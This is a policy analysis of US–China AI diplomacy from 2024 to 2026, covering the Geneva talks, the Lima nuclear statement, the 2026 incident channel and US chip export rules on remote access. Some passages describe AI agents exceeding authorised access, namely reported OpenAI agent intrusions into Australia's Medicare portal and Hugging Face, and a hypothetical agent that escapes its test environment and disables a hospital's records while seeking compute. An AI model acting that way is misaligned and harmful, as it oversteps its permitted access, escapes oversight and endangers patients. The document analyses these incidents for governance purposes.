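*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the familiar mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy experts. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says this mismatch caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade.

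The lists in the readouts fit this description only loosely. Chhabra and Center both came from bodies that make foreign and security policy, and four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or the economy. The Cyberspace Administration had taken the lead in writing China's AI rules, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park. The US Commerce Department housed both the AI safety institute and the office that administers export controls, and the readouts don't show which of them sent staff. Singer may still be right about who attended, because the readouts name nobody below the leaders. MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that the meeting focused on military uses of AI has less support. Neither readout mentions military AI or lists a defence ministry.

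The choice of chair reveals more about Beijing's priorities than the list of ministries does. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, while the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance. A commentary in Geopolitechs, written shortly after the meeting, concluded that Beijing treated the talks mainly as part of China–US relations and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. A later meeting supports this reading. When China held AI talks with Britain in May 2025, the head of the arms control department co-chaired them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the same four technology and economic bodies sent officials. Beijing may have changed its practice in the intervening year, but the arms control department could clearly have led the Geneva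 talks.

The mismatch between the delegations mattered less than their instructions, since each side had been told to raise a subject that the other did not want to discuss. Better-matched delegations would probably have had a better conversation. A Chinese specialist in testing models could have asked what evidence the Americans had for the risks they described, and might have taken the answer home. But the specialist could not have dropped Beijing's complaint about the chip controls, and no American engineer could have offered to relax them.

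### Two accounts of the meeting

Two years later, four people who had attended described the meeting to the Los Angeles Times. They said a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese soon disappointed. The Americans wanted to talk about loss of control, the risk that people would no longer be able to direct or stop an advanced AI system. The Chinese dismissed this as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. The high hopes are hard to reconcile with the briefing on the eve of the talks, at which American officials had taken care to promise nothing. Either the officials were managing expectations, or the attendees later remembered the hopes as higher than they had been.

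China's readout gives a calmer picture, describing the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. According to the version published by the Chinese government, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. They presented their views on the risks, their measures to govern them and ways to use AI for economic development. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, and stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression".

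In its readout, the US government called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Each government publicised its own grievance and omitted the other's. The Chinese readout confirms in a single sentence that the delegation raised the restrictions, and nothing in it suggests that anyone dismissed loss of control. That doesn't refute the four participants' account, because governments write these summaries to be polite and would be unlikely to record that their officials had dismissed a subject.

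The more interesting claims about the talks rest on one side's memory. The Los Angeles Times does not give the nationality of its four sources, but the former officials it quotes by name on the talks, Jake Sullivan and Daniel Remler, both served under Biden. Remler led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva. No Chinese participant has given a comparably detailed account, and the nearest substitutes come from people who were not at the talks. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, said in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that the Chinese had pointed out inappropriate American actions because they wanted AI to benefit all of mankind. Global Times is a state newspaper, so his comment is best read as the official argument.

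The Geopolitechs commentary is more informative because its author had taken part in several discussions between American and Chinese experts. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts worried about their country's right to develop AI and about how far US sanctions would reach. Some also thought China was already ahead in regulation, since its companies had to watermark content, use lawful training data and undergo safety evaluations, while the United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the next election. An official who shared that view would have been unreceptive to American lecturing on safety.

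### A second round without a date

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met Sullivan near Beijing at the end of August 2024. The Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, records an agreement to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". The same sentence also records a plan for a video call between the two countries' theatre commanders.

The two sides held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025, eight months after Geneva. A week after the meeting, a commentary by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend talks on AI altogether. Sullivan found his successors uninterested in continuing them. The change of government in Washington probably explains much of the lack of talks in 2025.

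### The trap and the bargaining chip

Sullivan believes Beijing feared a trap. If so, the suspicion is easy to understand, because the United States led in the most advanced models and was restricting the chips China needed to catch up. A common limit on dangerous capabilities could have preserved that lead. A day before the talks, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that the Biden administration also planned guardrails on American proprietary models to protect them from China and Russia. That same week, an American official told reporters that the two countries were competing to shape "the rules of the road".

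The problem with this explanation is that the Americans, at least by their own account, did not ask for a limit in Geneva. They wanted an exchange of views, though China could have seen even that as a first step towards limits. Its decision later that month not to sign the Seoul ministers' statement on shared risk thresholds fits that reading. A wish to bargain over export controls does not explain that refusal well, because nobody in Seoul was offering chips in return. But China has not given its reasons, and it may have objected to something else in the statement.

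Sullivan also offers a simpler reading, that the Chinese meant what they said. On this reading, they were less preoccupied than the Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Concerns about AGI therefore seemed abstract to a government that wanted AI in its factories. Remler doubts this, pointing out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories have complained about lacking compute. He thinks China fell behind at the frontier out of necessity rather than because it chose to pursue different goals.

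If Remler is right, the talk of "theoretical" risks was partly a negotiating position. But a shortage of compute shows only that Chinese companies wanted to build more powerful models, not that Foreign Ministry officials in 2024 expected those models to escape control. Singer reports that Chinese views have since changed. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. Sincere sceptics might well change their minds after tests like these, so the shift somewhat supports Sullivan's simpler reading.

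The other explanation is that Beijing used the talks to reopen the question of chips. The evidence for this is better, because Chinese and American sources agree that the Chinese delegation brought up the US restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the delegation tried to get the limits on technology transfers reversed and proposed joint research projects. Washington had publicly refused both the day before. Singer writes that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, looser export controls in exchange for stronger Chinese safety measures, but neither government's readout records such an offer.

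However, Chinese officials could raise a grievance without making it a condition. They complained about the controls at every level, in public and in private, so their complaints in Geneva are weak evidence of why they came. If China had mainly wanted to reopen the question, it would also have had reason to keep the meetings going. In August it did announce a second round, but "at an appropriate time" is too vague to show much eagerness.

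The bargaining explanation accounts better for what happened in Geneva, and the fear of a trap accounts better for China's reluctance to discuss limits elsewhere. They can easily both be true, because the chip controls made American intentions look worse. If China was bargaining, a concession on chips could have led to some progress on safety. If it feared a trap, the United States would have had to show that any limit would bind American companies as tightly as Chinese ones, which was hard to do with no federal law on the subject. What the two leaders did next rules out the strongest version of the bargaining explanation, in which Beijing would agree to nothing on AI until Washington made a concession on chips.

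### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, less than two weeks after Trump's election victory. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never jointly taken this position before. They agreed on it even though neither leader changed his position on chip export controls. Xi objected to the controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them, as Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

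The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. Either country could let AI analyse warnings of an attack or suggest targets and still honour the statement.

The statement also required little of either government. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side would have kept humans in charge for its own reasons, and that the negotiators bargained only over when and how to announce this. The statement did not limit how capable either country's models could become, so it could not hold back the country that was behind. China also didn't have to accept the American view of runaway AI, because the case for keeping a human in charge of a nuclear launch doesn't depend on AGI.

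The statement does not require either side to disclose anything. It has none of the seven elements of a reporting commitment. For example, it obliges nobody to report, specifies no event that would trigger a report and names no recipient. It also provides no way to check compliance. A duty to report AI incidents would be far more demanding.

Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the agreement still took "more than a year of negotiation", so work on it began by about the time of the Woodside summit, well before Geneva. The Chinese distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart somewhat from Russia's position in public. A reporter in Lima noted that China had declined to sign a text with a similar promise at a meeting in Seoul a few months earlier. Asked whether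 China's position had changed, Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

Track Two meetings had already covered the subject, and Shanahan credits them with making the agreement possible. By the Lima summit, Brookings and Tsinghua University had been running a dialogue on AI and national security for about five years. No public account traces the sentence in the leaders' text to a Track Two paper, though years of discussion may well have made the wording familiar to both governments.

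Sullivan hoped that the two countries would build on the Lima meeting, on both nuclear risk and AI safety. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry the AI agreement forward, Sullivan said he had no assurances. The nuclear statement could remain in effect without further meetings, but the Geneva dialogue depended on them, and it lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks.

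## The US–China incident channel, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived official talks on AI in 2026 and assigned them to their trade negotiators. Within a week of the first session in September, the two governments announced an incident channel, which is more than the Geneva dialogue produced. They have not said publicly which incidents the channel would cover or who would staff it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

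Little is public about the diplomacy that preceded the Beijing summit in May. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists an earlier article whose title raises the possibility that Mythos was restarting the two countries' AI safety talks. A restart prompted by Mythos would fit Bessent's interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

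Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent made a specific proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, Stanciuc reported. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official account, published the next day in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), put AI in the headline, but the Chinese side did not respond publicly to the proposal.

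Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the presidents' opening remarks gave little sign of a new agreement. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and Beijing confirmed both the next day.

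In a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is much less than evaluation access, since a government can explain how it tests models without letting anyone else test them. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Bessent also planned to discuss testing standards and the channel with He. The result Bessent publicised afterwards concerned military decisions.

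United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed a further round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had been working on the agenda and participant list. By early December, neither government appeared to have said whether the round took place or what it produced. China's Commerce Ministry can be quick to publicise such meetings. It announced on 25 November that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

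The silence is only weak evidence that either side cancelled the AI round. The two sides may have met and agreed to say nothing. They may also have counted Bessent's meeting with He in Shenzhen as the round, since VOA had expected the next one around the time of that summit. If neither meeting took place, the governments missed a deadline that both had announced two months earlier. The experts VOA interviewed would have been satisfied with a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices.

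### A dialogue inside the trade talks

According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that Bessent and He would establish the dialogue under the economic and trade consultations they already led, and that they had held its first session that month. By calling this session the first, the ministry left out the earlier meeting in Geneva, where a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation, and in effect started a new series under different leadership.

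The arrangement gives the dialogue more authority than its predecessor in Geneva had. Officials several ranks lower led the Geneva delegations, and nobody there could have traded a concession on AI for one on another issue. Bessent and He can at least take such an offer to their presidents. They also meet often. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, whereas the Geneva dialogue never reached a second round. The trade truce has an expiry date, so the negotiators have a reason to keep meeting even when they have nothing new to say about AI.

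*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, also recommends regular meetings. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and is useful to both. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because military talks broke off in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan that had nothing to do with safety at sea.

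A trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, shortages of rare earths and the loan of two pandas. A government protesting against a new tariff could postpone the next trade round, which would delay the AI talks too, without rejecting the incident channel itself. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and relations were already worsening in the weeks before that date. In late November, Beijing was answering questions about possible new American tariffs, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. At the start of December, it accused Washington of double standards in a dispute over rules for foreign companies, Sky News Arabia reported.

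The other risk is that none of the negotiators will know much about AI models. The American government's main civilian evaluators work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and neither government has said that evaluators will take part. The Treasury has some involvement with the subject, because Trump's June executive order gave it a role in designing the scheme for early access to models. But a trade negotiator can't judge whether a model that escaped from a test is a minor problem or an emergency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

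Bessent and He could fix this by bringing specialists to their meetings, as trade negotiators do for farm products or medical devices. It would be harder to protect the dialogue from a trade dispute, because both men also handle tariffs and their authority is what makes the arrangement attractive.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next meeting. Later statements by officials differ more.

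| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
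| Wider setting | A bilateral matter between the two leading AI powers | One of several channels, with the United Nations as the main one |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi, too, seemed to like "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, but it continued to write "AI" in its own texts.

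The disagreement could affect which incidents the channel covers. In most writing on AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to such systems would have had no incidents to cover in 2026. The administration plainly uses the term for AI in general. But according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*, the White House said that the two countries would use it for "applicable technologies", without listing them. Officials will need a better definition to decide whether an accident belongs in the channel.

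Both announcements also contain less than the United States had proposed in New York. Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of certain incidents. The agreed text only establishes a means of communication, and a government that never used it would not violate the text. The Chinese may have asked for the softer wording, or the Americans may have preferred it because American companies had caused most of the year's known incidents, so a duty to notify would have bound the United States first.

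The two sides seem closer on which subjects to discuss. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start. The centre does not speak for the Chinese government, but the overlap suggests that the two sides could agree on a first topic without settling what to call the technology.

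### What the channel still lacks

Of the seven elements of a reporting commitment, the public statements settle none completely.

| Element | What is public | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The two governments, through offices they have not named | Partly |
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents, which neither side has defined | No |
| To whom | The other government, again through an unnamed office | Partly |
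| How soon | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but there is no deadline | No |
| Content | Nothing | No |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | No |
| Consequence | Nothing on what either side does after an alert | No |

After the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. EconoTimes found similar gaps in mid-November, two days before the Shenzhen summit. The two governments may have settled more in private.

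The notification threshold is the hardest element to settle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal the way it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the United States would have had to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, because the agent read some files and did no serious damage.

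A low threshold would oblige each government to tell its main rival about embarrassing lapses by its own companies. Read literally, Triolo's trigger would even cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. Washington would be unlikely to agree to report that to Beijing. If the threshold is high, the channel may go unused for so long that officials forget how to use it.

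*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter Logogram, proposes a voluntary channel that carries only technical information and stays in use through regular exchanges when there is no emergency. Governments could then start without an agreed threshold. The drawback is that neither government could infer anything from the other's silence. If an American power company suffered a strange failure and Beijing had sent no alert, Washington could not rule out that a Chinese model was involved.

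The channel's staffing depends on its design. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulatory bodies. A few engineers could run a voluntary exchange of technical information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that a message about an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents. For that, the engineers would also need contacts at the White House and in the Chinese leadership.

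Staff and a threshold would help little if companies didn't tell their own governments about incidents, so Triolo says domestic reporting rules have to come first. California's law sends reports to a state office, and China's rules may not cover an accident with an autonomous agent. Trump has agreed to a channel but resists the kind of rule that would supply it with information. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

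### An accidental attack on a hospital

Chan's example of an incident for the channel was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose the hospital is in Wuhan and the attacker is an agent that an American company was testing internally. The agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into the hospital's network while looking for computing power, and disables its patient records system.

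The hospital's staff notice first and will probably suspect criminals, because criminals attack hospitals for ransom. Chinese investigators may trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States, but they can't tell from that whether a criminal, a company or an American intelligence agency was responsible. Tsinghua CISS warned in a separate text that each country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China also fears that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack.

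The American company could correct the mistake if it knew about the attack. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach nearly eight weeks after it happened. Shutting down a hospital leaves more traces than reading a few files, so this company might find out within days, perhaps from the news. Its lawyers would then have to decide whom to tell. In California, the company would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident met the law's definition and put someone in imminent danger. That authority might pass the report to Washington. An official there would have to know that the channel existed, get permission to use it and find the right person in Beijing, who would have to reach the hospital. Any of these steps could fail. Services Australia at first missed even an email that OpenAI sent it directly.

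Deadlines like those in the invented clause, 72 hours for the company and another 48 for the institute, would be far too long. The hospital could wait five days for an explanation while Chinese leaders decided how to respond to what they might believe was an American attack.

Everyone in the chain would also have something to withhold. The company would prefer not to name the model or explain how its safeguards failed. The US government might not want to describe the security flaw the agent used, in case American hospitals had the same flaw and had not yet fixed it. The Chinese government might hide the extent of the damage and how it had traced the intrusion. A minimal alert could leave all this out. It would have to include the internet addresses the agent had used and a statement that the attack was an accident and that the company had stopped the agent.

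Such an alert might not convince anyone, because a state that had attacked the hospital on purpose would send the same message. To be believed, the Americans would have to add evidence they would normally keep secret, such as the agent's logs. Chinese investigators could learn from the logs that nobody had ordered the attack, but also what the model can do and how the company tests it. Confidentiality therefore affects whether the channel works at all. Triolo similarly says that its durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

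Logogram would handle clearly adversarial attacks by a state through other channels. This is sensible once somebody has established who was responsible, but nobody in Wuhan would know that in the first hours. The two governments would have to let unexplained incidents into the channel and later move out any that proved to be state attacks.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone in any country could run an agent built on one without the developer knowing. If such an agent shut down an American hospital, Beijing might have nothing to report. American investigators would probably learn the facts first and want to ask the Chinese side what it knew. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as alerts, but public descriptions so far mention only incidents and warnings.

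### Chip controls and the November rule

In New York, Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the equipment for making them. American officials repeated before Shenzhen that the controls were not up for negotiation, but this position could bind only the American side. In the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who was in Geneva, said he expected the Chinese to raise the controls anyway because they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping any talks on export controls separate from talks on AI risk, but in the trade consultations the same people hear about both.

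On 16 November, three days before the summit and hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

The decision followed months of argument within the administration. Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a tougher rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes the rules, preferred a less restrictive one. Bessent made the split fairly clear when he said on television that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Trump described two views, that the United States should not insult China and that it should do what it had to, and added, "You can't say either is wrong or right." Those who wanted a harder line gained strength from a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which Beijing called a smear, and from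 the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections.

Bessent, who invited China to cooperate on AI incidents, had therefore also pushed for the rule that China most resented. Remler reads this as a deliberate signal that Bessent takes AI risks seriously but will not give up chip controls to reduce them. The signal has some value because it gives China a reason not to wait for a better offer. It also makes the suspicion of a trap that Sullivan described more plausible, because from Beijing the lead American negotiator appeared to be asking for information about Chinese AI accidents in the same week that he helped restrict Chinese AI.

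The restrictions were serious because China had been forecast to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. The forecast came from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. The ministry also announces the results of the AI dialogue, so one Chinese ministry already deals with both subjects.

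Beijing did not retaliate at once, and the summit and farm talks went ahead. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that different American agencies had "different practices". The split in Washington may have helped, because it let Beijing treat the rule as the work of some officials rather than as Trump's settled policy. Bessent later played down the split, saying that everyone was following the president's instructions.

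The rule's effect on the AI dialogue is less clear. If the round planned for 27 November did not take place, the rule is an obvious possible cause. The farm group had met that same week, so a general freeze in relations can't be the explanation. China would have had to single out AI, which would be a logical response to a rule on AI chips. The two sides may also not have finished preparing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought even before the rule that the modest results of the Washington summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

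### The spoken agreement on military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the limit in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target. The last would allow a general to approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

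VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's Foreign Ministry said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. In Washington in September, Xi had said much the same about human control. The Chinese account is therefore compatible with Bessent's, but also with Xi having merely repeated his usual position.

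Although the 2024 Lima statement covered only the use of nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but the only public account of it comes from one American official, whose department does not run the armed forces. A Chinese official could therefore later deny that Xi agreed to any of it without contradicting a published text. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

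The written and spoken promises also belong to different tracks. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nobody has said which of the two channels a commander should use if an AI system fires by mistake.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the principle. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with humans. He also thinks governments lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Chinese scholar who warned about misread malfunctions has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, which could supply some of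 those scenarios. Defence officials would have to take part in these exercises, but neither government has said that the trade-led dialogue includes any.

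## Reporting on computing power: chip export conditions and draft verification schemes

The American chip rule published three days before the Shenzhen summit has much of what the incident channel lacks, including a numerical threshold, deadlines and a list of facts to report. The United States could write it without anyone else's consent. Governments use export controls mainly to keep technology from a rival, but they can also require buyers, as a condition of a licence, to report where the chips are and who uses them. Several groups of researchers want to base an international AI agreement on the same kind of information.

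### What the November rule makes companies disclose

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve customers in China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule that took effect three days later.

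The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule determines a company's nationality by where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers a customer from a third country who trains models for a Chinese company.

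The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

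Separately, sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the US government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month on what it has sold them. The table shows the main disclosures, drawn from the official text and from summaries in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

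| Who discloses | What | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre outside the United States | How it checks its customers, and whether anyone from China or another restricted country owns or controls them | Its chip supplier, before the sale |
| An exporter selling to American companies in the five countries | The parties and their parent companies, the destination, any other end users, the type and number of chips, the date | The bureau, by the first business day of the next month |
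| A supplier of chips that only recommend products or content | The customer, the amount of computing power, the checks it has made | The bureau, to qualify for an exemption |
| A data centre that already rents large amounts to Chinese companies | Its existing service, when it applies for a licence | The bureau, in time to have the licence within 90 days |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to discuss its customers, its supplier has to presume that a licence is necessary. Few operators will risk losing their supply of chips to protect a customer's privacy. The Commerce Department says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or wider licence requirements.

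This information shows Washington who has computing power, but little about what they do with it. A data centre operator could answer every question truthfully while a customer trained a dangerous model, as long as neither the customer nor anyone it trained the model for was from a restricted country. The rule is meant to deny computing power to certain companies and collects only the information needed for that, so it contains no transparency commitment like those the G7 and the Council of Europe negotiated.

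Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to tell companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already barred chip shipments if a Chinese company would be the main remote user, and it advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the old advice would have to report conduct it had good reason to think was legal, and its lawyers may well advise it not to.

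### Earlier conditions and the agreement with the Emirates

The US government had tied chip exports to information before, though less directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and dozens of countries in between, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had national caps. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a company in this middle group could obtain more than six times its whole country's allowance by qualifying as a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to review its compliance programme and its business with embargoed countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally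 abolished it.

Two other measures from 2025 were meant to make companies check their customers more closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for chip factories and packaging firms to check that they complied with export rules. Guidance from May 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre trained models for a Chinese company. The new rule goes further than the guidance by requiring suppliers to obtain the data centre's answers and be able to show them to the government.

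The United Arab Emirates signed a separate framework on AI cooperation with the United States in May 2025, and Washington approved chip sales to its government and certain companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the Emirates promised in return to match the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. When American officials relaxed the controls further in July 2026, they also cited the country's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of sensitive technology.

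Under the July rule, chips can go to listed buyers in the Emirates without a licence. The list includes government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Other companies can apply, and the bureau then assesses their record and their ability to comply. Two local firms, G42 and Core42, have approval only until 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). After that they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply as other companies do.

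Under the Emirati system, officials examine the buyer in advance, whereas the monthly reports for the five listed countries track individual shipments. Officials probably learn more about a company through advance approval, but what they learn goes out of date as the company's customers change. The expiry date partly corrects for this, because G42 and Core42 will have to satisfy Washington again. Neither arrangement gives the importing country much information about American chips or models in return.

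### Singapore, Malaysia and Pax Silica
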